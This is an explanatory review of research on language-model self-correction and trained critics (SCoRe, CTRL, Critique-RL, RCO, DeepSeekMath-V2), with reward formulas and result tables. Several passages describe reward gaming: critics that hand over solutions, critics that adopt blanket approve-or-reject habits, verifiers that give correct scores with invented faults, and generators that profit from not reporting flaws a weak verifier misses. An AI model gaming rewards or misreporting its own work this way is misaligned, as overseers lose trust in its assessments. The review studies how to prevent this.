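*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models fail to correct errors in their own output, even though they correct the same kind of error when it comes from somebody else. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made corrections more likely, so the models had at least some ability to correct themselves that they were not using.

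### Training with an answer key

If models have an unused ability to correct themselves, training might bring it out. The trainer can use known answers as an outside check during training, then remove them so that the finished model works alone.

SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own answers (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*). The model solves a problem, receives a standard instruction saying there might be an error, and solves the problem again. It writes no separate critique. An answer checker scores both attempts, but the scores are not included in the model's input.

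The first method tried, supervised fine-tuning on successful corrections, had two problems. The model learned to correct the mistakes it had made before training but not the new ones it made afterwards. It also learned to leave its answer almost unchanged, because a good first answer followed by no correction fits the training data well. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's second attempt at an answer also taught it to change almost nothing.

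SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, with a KL penalty that keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would write. This forces the model to improve by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

With α = 2, for example, the second attempt earns a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

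Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on 500 held-out problems from the MATH benchmark fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between those two changes, −11.2 and +4.4. Reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8 per cent, so learning to self-correct added 2.6 points to the final accuracy but required a second answer. On programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy after training rose from 52.4 per cent on the first attempt to 64.6 per cent on the second.

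SCoRe also did well when each method generated the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent answers added 7.4 points. When half of the 32 were corrections, the vote added 10.5 points.

A more recent approach trains the model's judgment directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer mathematics questions and labelled its answers by comparing them with reference answers. They then rewarded the model for correctly judging whether its own answers were right, but not for solving the problems. Half of the examples were right and half wrong, so the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict. The researchers compared this model on six mathematics benchmarks with one trained in the usual way, using GRPO, to solve the problems.

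| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Trained to solve: accuracy | Tokens per answer | Trained to judge: accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Learning to judge produced about the same accuracy as learning to solve, with much shorter answers. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest accuracy for the smallest model (22.7 per cent) and the largest (40.3 per cent). The middle-sized model reached 29.4 per cent with alternation, about the same as with learning to judge alone.

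The paper also argues that the benefit goes only one way, because learning to solve does not make a model a better judge. The evidence is clear in the smallest model. Training it to solve left its accuracy in judging another model's solutions at about 46 per cent, while training it to judge raised this to 62. In the largest model, both kinds of training helped almost equally, raising accuracy from 64.5 per cent to 68.8 after training to solve and 69.5 after training to judge. All three models are small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. The reward also covers only the verdict, not the reasons for it.

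### What newer models can do

The models in the 2023 tests are now obsolete, and many of their successors are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought that often include self-checking. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that eight reasoning models wrote after reaching their first candidate answer to mathematics problems. Over 90 per cent of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and mostly under 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. These figures exclude any mistakes the models caught before reaching a candidate answer, so they probably understate how useful self-checking is.

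*RefineBench* (2025) tested separate rounds of revision on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, with a checklist for each problem. Over five rounds, most models improved little without feedback but significantly with it. Reasoning models had trouble too, because they kept working on aspects they had already addressed and missed the rest. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning during self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models.

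Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable recent results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They gave five models one chance to revise, with no outside check. The table shows accuracy before and after revision for three of them. The Gemini column shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except in the last row, which shows Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
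|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 97.0 → 100 |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Self-correction therefore no longer usually lowers accuracy. The largest gains came on the logical formulas, where a model can check its answer by substituting the values. This is the kind of exception that Kamoi and colleagues had described. On these formulas, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

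On the expert questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 11 per cent correctly at first. It then abandoned about three-quarters of those correct answers but corrected a slightly larger number of wrong ones. This looks more like answering the questions again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a majority vote, so their results can't show whether self-correction was a good use of the extra computation.

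### Two questions to ask of any result

Two questions help in assessing a claim that a model improved by criticising itself: did the critic see a reference answer or anything derived from one, and who or what supplied the score that decided what to keep, when to stop or what to reinforce? It helps to ask both questions about training and again about use. Every experiment needs known answers to measure final accuracy, which is harmless if those answers didn't affect any earlier step.

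| Result | What the critic had besides the answer | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Examples of good feedback | The model, which could decide to stop |
| Constitutional AI, revision stage | A principle written by people | None, as every round of revisions was kept |
| Huang and colleagues, large gains | A sign that the answer was wrong, since the loop had continued | Known answers, during the test itself |
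| Huang and colleagues, losses | Nothing | None |
| SCoRe | A standard instruction | Known answers or tests in training, none in use |
| Trained self-verification | Nothing | Known answers in training, none in use |

If the loop used known answers during the test, the result does not show that the model can correct itself, because users will not have those answers. If the loop used them only in training, as in SCoRe, the finished model may have learned to correct itself, and testing it on held-out problems can confirm this. If the model supplied both the comment and the score, a higher score could simply mean that it has learned to produce output it scores highly, so the claim needs an independent measurement. A critic that did see the reference answer may still give poor advice. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating mistakes even when given the correct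 solution.

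## Critics trained on whether their advice works: CTRL and Critique-RL

A model that criticizes its own answers often misses its mistakes, so several research groups have trained a separate critic instead. That requires a score for critiques. Grading a comment directly is hard, but running a program's tests or comparing a result with a known one is easy. CTRL and Critique-RL therefore judge a critique by what happens next. The generator writes an answer, the critic comments on it, the generator revises, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is correct. The goal is to maximize

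expected reward = Σ P(critique) × P(correct revision, given that critique)

where the sum runs over all the critiques the critic might write. Suppose it writes critique A 80 per cent of the time and critique B 20 per cent, and that the generator succeeds after A 10 per cent of the time and after B 50 per cent. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the critic wrote each of them half the time, it would be 0.30, so training makes B more likely.

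Training changes only the critic's weights, so when two critiques of the same answer lead to different results, the difference comes from the critiques or from chance. But the generator itself doesn't improve, so the gains last only while the critic is available. Each round also requires two more model calls.

### CTRL

CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning) trains a critic for competitive programming. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, as both the generator and the starting point for the critic. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The 18,820 training problems come with tests, but the finished critic does not need tests.

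The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, because an untrained critic writes too few useful critiques for reinforcement learning to build on. The generator writes a program, and its test results become a hint for the model writing the critique. If the program passes, the hint is to give brief praise. If it fails completely, the hint is to recommend starting again. Otherwise, the hint contains the error message or the test input with the expected and actual outputs. Xie and colleagues discard critiques that mention the hint, then train the critic to write the remaining ones without seeing the hint.

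The second stage applies GRPO to critiques instead of answers. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, the generator revises the program once for each, and each revision scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Each critique gets the score of its revision, so the critic learns nothing if all eight revisions fail. Xie and colleagues first tried Proximal Policy Optimization, but its extra network gave unstable estimates of how good a critique was.

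The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Every figure is a percentage of all programs, so the last three columns are linked. For example, in CTRL's first round, 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76.

| Critic | Passing at the end | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, shown test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
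| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL after the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL after both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The critic from the first stage broke 3.03 per cent of all programs. Only 7.88 per cent were correct to begin with, so it broke 38 per cent of the correct ones, which reinforcement learning cut to 11 per cent. In one round, GPT-4o fixed slightly more programs than CTRL, but CTRL had the better overall result because it broke fewer. CTRL also matched the untrained model that was given test results, although CTRL was given none.

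Although training used only single rounds, further rounds kept helping. Over five rounds, the pass rate rose from 7.88 to 16.24 per cent, which is the 106.1 per cent relative improvement given in the paper's abstract. Gains were much smaller on easier problems. Five rounds raised the pass rate from 30.54 to 33.39 per cent on LiveCodeBench, and from 77.83 to 78.68 per cent on the basic Python problems of MBPP+. Revised programs tended to be slower. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61 per cent ran out of time after one round, compared with 10.54 per cent of first attempts. In one example, the critic advises replacing a fast counting method with nested loops that check every substring.

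Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o, a stronger generator. On CodeContests, five rounds with the critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.61 to 25.45 per cent, while five rounds of GPT-4o criticizing itself left it at 20.61. They present this as evidence that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. On LiveCodeBench, however, CTRL's training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o, which reached 34.11 per cent with the trained critic, 35.54 with the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder and 35.18 with its own critiques.

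### Counting fixes and losses

For example, a generator might get 60 of 100 answers right. A bold critic might then fix 12 of the 40 wrong answers but spoil 6 of the 60 right ones, while a careful critic might fix 8 and spoil 1.

| | Right before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold critic | 60 | 12 | 6 | 66 | +6 |
| Careful critic | 60 | 8 | 1 | 67 | +7 |

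The careful critic produces more right answers overall, even though it fixes a third fewer wrong ones. The difference grows if the generator is better. If 90 of 100 answers start out right and the rates stay the same, the bold critic would fix 3 wrong answers and spoil 9 right ones, lowering the total to 84. The careful critic would fix 2 and spoil one or two, leaving the total about the same.

In general, if a is the share of answers that are right at first,

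net gain = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × spoil rate

The same rates determine the effect of repeated revision. Xie and colleagues model it as a chain in which each round fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones at constant rates. With unlimited rounds, accuracy would settle at fix rate / (fix rate + spoil rate), regardless of where it started. For the bold critic, this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent, so it helps a generator below that level and harms one above it. For the careful critic, the level is about 92 per cent. Real loops usually stop when the critic approves the answer, which makes accurate verdicts even more important.

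On MBPP+, where Qwen2.5-Coder already solved most problems, five rounds of critiques from GPT-4o lowered the pass rate from 77.83 to 74.60 per cent. The critiques fixed 4.34 per cent of programs but broke 7.57 per cent. CTRL's critiques fixed fewer programs, 3.23 per cent, but broke only 2.38 per cent.

A generator can also contribute to spoiled answers by accepting bad criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the generator rather than the critic, giving it supportive, neutral or opposing feedback at random. It uses a different reward for each of the four combinations of right or wrong before and after the feedback. Scoring only the final answer would give the same reward for abandoning a right answer as for failing a problem that was too hard.

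### Why rewarding the revision is not enough

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities a critic needs. Discriminability is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which the paper measures by how often the critic's verdict is correct. Helpfulness is the ability to give advice that leads to a fix. A critic can have one without the other. For example, it can spot that a solution is wrong but suggest a useless change.

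Critique-RL first tried three rewards based only on the generator's answers, using a 3-billion-parameter model on the school math problems in GSM8K.

| First answer → revision | Revision correct | Change in correctness | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. Its critiques caused fewer right answers to be turned wrong but became little better at getting wrong ones fixed. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so it got more wrong answers fixed without really reducing the number of right answers turned wrong. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong first answers and worse at judging the other kind.

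The rewards help explain this. The first two differ only by an amount that depends on the first answer, which the critic cannot affect, so they rank critiques of the same answer identically. Suppose a critic cannot tell whether an answer is right, and urging a change fixes 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 30 per cent of right ones. Under the first two rewards, urging a change raises the expected reward only if the answer is more likely wrong than right. The generator got about two-thirds of the GSM8K problems right, so an unsure critic does better to approve. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2 while fixing a wrong one raises it by 1, so the critic should urge a change unless the answer is at least five times as likely to be right as wrong. In both cases, the critic can raise its reward by adopting a general habit instead of learning to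 judge each answer.

### The two stages of Critique-RL

Critique-RL adds a reward for the verdict itself. After some supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of reinforcement learning ignores revisions and trains only discriminability:

verdict reward = 1 if the critic's verdict matches the known correctness of the first answer, otherwise 0

first-stage objective = verdict reward − β × KL(fine-tuned critic ‖ current critic)

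The KL penalty keeps the critic close to its starting point. The second stage adds the revision and keeps the verdict reward:

second-stage objective = revision reward + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × KL(first-stage critic ‖ current critic)

The revision reward is 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one. The KL penalty now keeps the critic close to the good judge that the first stage produced. The main text gives β₁, the weight on a correct verdict, as 0.2. With that value, a critic earns 1.2 for a correct verdict followed by a correct revision, 1 if only the revision is correct and 0.2 if only the verdict is. An appendix gives β₁ as 0.9, which would make the verdict almost as important as the revision.

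Xi and colleagues compared Critique-RL with a critic trained only by supervised fine-tuning and with their own version of CTRL for mathematics. In the results below, the generator and critic each have 7 billion weights. "Answers" is the percentage correct after one revision, and "verdicts" is how often the critic judged the first answer correctly.

| Critic | MATH: answers | Verdicts | GSM8K: answers | Verdicts | AQuA: answers | Verdicts |
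|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | – | 75.66 | – | 63.39 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.84 | 67.59 | 78.77 | 79.42 | 59.45 | 68.67 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 71.42 | 81.35 | 83.44 | 64.96 | 71.66 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 85.20 | 87.72 | 90.43 | 65.75 | 78.09 |

Critique-RL improved on having no critic by an average of 9.02 points, the paper's headline figure. It beat CTRL by an average of 3.9 points, which is the better measure of what the verdict reward adds. On two sets of problems from outside the training data, it beat CTRL by 4.6 and 0.3 points.

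With the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6 per cent correct answers and 82.8 per cent correct verdicts. Skipping the first stage but keeping the verdict reward in the second lowered these to 47.6 and 79.7 per cent. Keeping the first stage but removing the verdict reward and its KL penalty from the second lowered them to 47.3 and 77.7 per cent. CTRL, which never rewards verdicts, reached only 69.3 per cent correct verdicts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewarding verdicts at all, with a little more from splitting the training into two stages.

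Critique-RL's improvement came from better advice as well as better judging. When Xi and colleagues told the system which first answers were wrong, so that the critic only had to give advice, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 63.1 per cent on MATH with Critique-RL and 57.6 per cent with CTRL. This test uses known answers during the loop, so its scores are little guide to performance in normal use.

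*RefCritic* (2025) and *ProCrit* (2026) use similar pairs of rewards, *RefCritic* for mathematics and *ProCrit* for detecting sarcasm in images with text. DeepSeekMath-V2 also rewards accurate scores, but it checks the comments as well.

### Is a separate critic worth it?

The extra computation could instead go into training the generator or sampling more answers. Xi and colleagues tested both on MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought the generator to 49.78 per cent, and a majority vote over three of its answers reached 52.39. One answer, critique and revision with Critique-RL scored 58.40. With four such sequences and a vote, Critique-RL reached 65.91, against 56.75 for twelve answers from the trained generator. This is the sort of equal-compute comparison that Kamoi and colleagues asked for, and Critique-RL is clearly ahead. Its lead over SCoRe,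 which trains one model to correct itself, is smaller. SCoRe scored 56.52 per cent without a second model, 1.88 points below a single Critique-RL sequence.

A trained critic can also help a generator it wasn't trained with, but the gains are smaller. Critique-RL's 7-billion-parameter critic raised a 72-billion-parameter generator's accuracy from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent on 500 MATH problems and from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. It improved the TheoremQA answers even though only 46.6 per cent of its verdicts on them were right. The other critics' verdicts were right 21 to 23 per cent of the time, about what a critic would get by approving everything. But since nearly four-fifths of the answers were wrong, a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 79 per cent.

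### RCO: when there is no right answer

Summaries and conversations have no answer key, so Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO) replaces the correctness check with a preference (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*). The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the generator writes five revisions for each critique. A judge model compares each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order, because judges can favor an answer for its position. A critique's score, called its critique utility, is the share of its ten comparisons that the revisions win, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, six wins, two ties and two losses give a score of 0.7.

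Training then aims for

new probability of a critique = old probability × exp(utility/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(utility/β) over the critiques. This resembles the weighting of refinements in ILF. With β = 0.5 and just two critiques, with utilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first should become 1.38 times as likely as before and the second 0.62 times. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between the logarithms of its actual and target probabilities.

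Yu and colleagues tested RCO on conversation, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 as the judge. With an 8-billion-weight critic, revisions compared with the first answers scored 75.8 per cent before the critic was trained and 84.3 after RCO. Training the critic on a judge model's preferences between critiques, without looking at revisions, lowered the score from 75.8 to 72.9. But generators that revised without a critique scored 72.6, so much of the 84.3 comes from having a second try, as in the ILF experiments.

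People's judgments also show why it matters to look at the revision, since a critique that reads well may not be the one that helps most. Evaluators preferred RCO's critiques to those of the critic trained on critique preferences by 38.0 to 29.5 per cent, with the rest ties. They preferred the revisions that resulted from RCO's critiques by 47.5 to 27.0 per cent. On conversations, however, they preferred the other critic's critiques.

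The reverse problem remains, since a capable generator can improve its answer while ignoring the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, use a judge that reads the task, first answer, critique and revision together. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the generator followed the advice and whether that aspect of the answer improved. They also train the generator instead of keeping it fixed. After each round of critic training, they train the generator to prefer its successful revisions to its first answers, then adapt the critic to the changed generator. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench from 72.33 to 76.72.

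In a separate comparison without training, Kim and colleagues found that a judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but a given generator's revisions were hardly better with them. Larger generators made better use of the same critiques. This may partly explain why CTRL's critic, which was trained with one generator, had mixed results with GPT-4o.

### Critics that hand over the solution

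Under all these rewards, the critic can take a shortcut by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in its comment for the generator to copy. The final answer would still be correct, so a user might not mind, but the experiment would then measure how well the critic solves problems. Such a critic would also be little help to a generator stronger than itself.

CTRL prompts the critic with the instruction "Do NOT provide direct solutions", but its reward does not penalize them. Discarding critiques that mention the hint does not prevent them either, since a critique can contain a full solution without mentioning the hint. The sample critiques in the paper contain no finished programs, although one sets out the corrected algorithm step by step. CTRL does not report how many problems the trained critic solves alone, which would help to show how much of the gain comes from the critic's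 own solutions.

The shortcut of simply stating the answer in the critique is easier in mathematics, where the answer may be a single number. Critique-RL's verdict reward does not prevent this, because a critic that has solved the problem can also check whether the first answer matches its own, and so earn both rewards. Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess 600 critiques that had led to a fix. It judged the verdict correct in 96.2 per cent of them and rated 93.3 per cent as high quality. Xi and colleagues do not report how many critiques simply stated the answer.

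RCO's reward doesn't discourage handing over a solution either, so a critic that supplied a polished rewrite could score very well. Yu and colleagues value detailed revision steps because they are easy for generators to follow, but adding detail brings the steps closer to a finished answer. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains critics for agents, limits this with a prompt that allows only one or two high-level suggestions.

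## A critic whose comments are also checked: DeepSeekMath-V2

CTRL and Critique-RL reward a critic when its advice leads to a correct revision, and Critique-RL also rewards a correct verdict. Neither checks whether the comment is true, so a critic can reach the right verdict and give a wrong reason for it. This is a serious problem for mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to compare with a known answer. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, adds a second model that checks whether the faults listed in the critic's comment are real.

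### Reward models that comment before they score

The simplest way to tie a comment to a score is to have one model write the comment first and then compute the score with the comment in view. A standard reward model, of the kind used in RLHF, skips the comment. Its training on human preferences raises

chance that the preferred answer wins = 1 / (1 + exp(score of rejected answer − score of preferred answer))

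For example, if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, this chance is 0.88. In 2024, Ankner and colleagues introduced Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) models, which write a critique of the answer before scoring it. CLoud models learned to write critiques from a stronger model's examples, which a developer whose own model is the strongest doesn't have.

Critic-RM does without the stronger model. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a mark from 1 to 10. Two filters follow:

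1. The trainer keeps a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average mark.
2. The same Llama model either merges the critiques into summaries or marks the critiques themselves, in which case the trainer keeps the best two.

The reward model first learns only to write the surviving critiques. During a second pass through the data, training gradually shifts to predicting preferences, because reward models tend to overfit when they train on the same preferences repeatedly.

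The table shows how often each model picked the better answer on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. The last column averages the scores from 32 critiques of each answer.

| Model | One critique | 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, prompted as a judge | 84.1% | – |
| Standard reward model (no critique) | 86.4% | – |
| CLoud | 87.6% | 88.5% |
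| Critic-RM with summaries | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| Critic-RM with ranking | 90.5% | 91.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 3.7 to 7.3 per cent combines two comparisons. Critic-RM beat the standard reward model by 3.7 to 4.7 per cent and the prompted judge, which was not trained on these preferences, by 6.2 to 7.3 per cent. The gain over the standard model is relative and equals 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. Critic-RM also beat CLoud, which Yu, Chen and colleagues retrained on the same preferences, by 2.0 to 2.9 points. This comparison better shows what the filtered critiques add. Nemotron, a standard reward model with 340 billion weights, scored 92.0 per cent without writing critiques.

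Critic-RM's comments also seem useful in themselves. When a small Llama model used them to correct answers to reasoning problems, it got 74 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent using critiques from the untrained 70-billion-weight model. But the filters don't ensure that a particular comment is true. Human preferences are used only in the first filter, which is based on the marks and not the text, so a critique that praises the better answer for a bad reason can pass. The second filter does assess the text, but it relies on the model's judgement of its own critiques, with no outside check.

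### Grading proofs

The critic in DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof. It writes an analysis of the proof's faults and ends with one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

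For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

verifier reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the output contains an analysis and a score in the required layout, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier's reward is 1 if it also scores the proof 0, 0.5 if it scores it 0.5, and 0 if it scores it 1.

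### The right score with invented faults

This reward measures only the accuracy of the score. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the expert scores it 0. A verifier could miss the division, criticize a correct step, score the proof 0 and still earn the full reward. A generator using this analysis to fix the proof would rewrite the correct step and leave the error in place.

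The answer in DeepSeekMath-V2 is a meta-verifier, a second critic that grades analyses instead of proofs. Mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses on the same three-level scale, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their scores. The verifier's reward then gained a third factor:

verifier reward = format × score accuracy × analysis quality

The factors multiply, so a correct score cannot make up for a worthless analysis. The table shows this calculation for the proof with the faulty division, assuming the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly.

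| Verifier's output | Score accuracy | Analysis quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0 and names the division | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores 0, names the division and adds an invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores 0 and names only invented faults | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores 1 and finds no fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the analysis gets full marks despite missing a fatal error, because the meta-verifier's instructions limit it to the faults that the verifier reported. It must accept an analysis that reports none, even if the proof has obvious errors. This makes its job easier, since confirming a reported fault takes less skill than finding one. Only the score term penalizes missed faults, and it does so weakly when the faults are minor. For example, a verifier that gives full marks to a proof worth 0.5 still earns a reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

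With the extra factor, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. A test of scores alone would therefore have shown no difference between the two verifiers. However, the quality figures come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. New grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

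### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The verifier's score can serve directly as the reward for a generator that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues found that this was not enough for hard problems, which often need several rounds of revision. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. This is the weakness of self-critique with no outside check, and the researchers dealt with it by training on the self-assessment too. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis and score of its own, and earns

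generator reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

self-assessment = (1 − |generator's score − verifier's score|) × analysis quality

The verifier supplies the proof score and also grades the quality of the generator's analysis, since its later training covers both tasks. These are the rewards in some typical cases:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
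|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores itself 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 1 | Scores itself 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Scores itself 0.5 and names the real faults | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Scores itself 1 and reports no faults | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | Scores itself 0 and names the real faults | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | Scores itself 1 and reports no faults | 0 |

For any given proof, the generator gets the highest reward by assessing it accurately. But a better proof earns more reward than an accurate assessment of a bad one, so the generator does best by finding and fixing the faults in its draft before it answers. The self-assessment term also helps when every proof in a group is wrong. Admitting that a proof fails earns more reward than falsely claiming it succeeds, so the generator can at least learn to recognize its failures.

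The reward depends on the verifier's judgment. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof and the generator also rates it correct, the generator receives the full 1.00, and reporting the flaw would lower its reward. The generator's prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know", but this holds only for errors that the verifier can find.

### Improving the verifier and generator in turn

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier misses more of them. DeepSeek therefore alternated between training the two. In each round, it trained the verifier first, then trained a copy of it to write proofs as the generator. It then fine-tuned a model on selected good outputs so that it could both verify and write proofs, and the next round's verifier started from that model.

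The verifier needs correct scores for the new proofs, and experts take longer to grade them as the errors get harder to see. The researchers automated the work in three steps:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, several meta-verifications vote on whether the faults are real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. The rest go to human experts or out of the data set.

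Repetition makes an unreliable verifier more reliable. If a single reading has a 20 per cent chance of catching a particular error, 16 independent readings have a 97 per cent chance of catching it at least once. However, readings by the same model are not fully independent, and repetition doesn't help with the kinds of error that the verifier never notices. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure.

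### Results

DeepSeek tested the final model on recent competitions with a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses. It then took the 64 best proofs and paired each one with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported faults. From each proof-analysis pair, it wrote a new proof. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 of its checks. Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem.

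| Competition | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The olympiad results were at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. The rule about passing 64 checks also shows why invented faults do so much harm. If a verifier raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of readings, a perfect proof would have a 53 per cent chance of passing all 64.

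In a test that used less compute, on 31 problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist, the generator revised its proofs using only its own assessments, stopping when it gave a proof full marks or reached eight attempts. Proofs improved as the limit on attempts rose. The proofs the generator scored highest were also much better than average, so its self-assessments were informative. The final verifier graded these proofs. It also graded a comparison on 91 other problems, in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the generator was trained to score well with a verifier of this kind, the competition grades are better evidence.

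The experiments do not include a generator trained with the same method but without the meta-verifier. The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 shows that the extra check changed the analyses, but without that comparison, it is unknown how much the check contributed to the olympiad and Putnam results.

### Tests of the reasons in 2026

Several groups have since measured how often a critic is right for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts analyze 888 model-written proofs from university mathematics and mark the step containing the first fatal error. Models then judged the same proofs, and a checking model compared each judgment with the expert's analysis. The checking model's conclusions about these comparisons matched those of human experts 96.7 per cent of the time.

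| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

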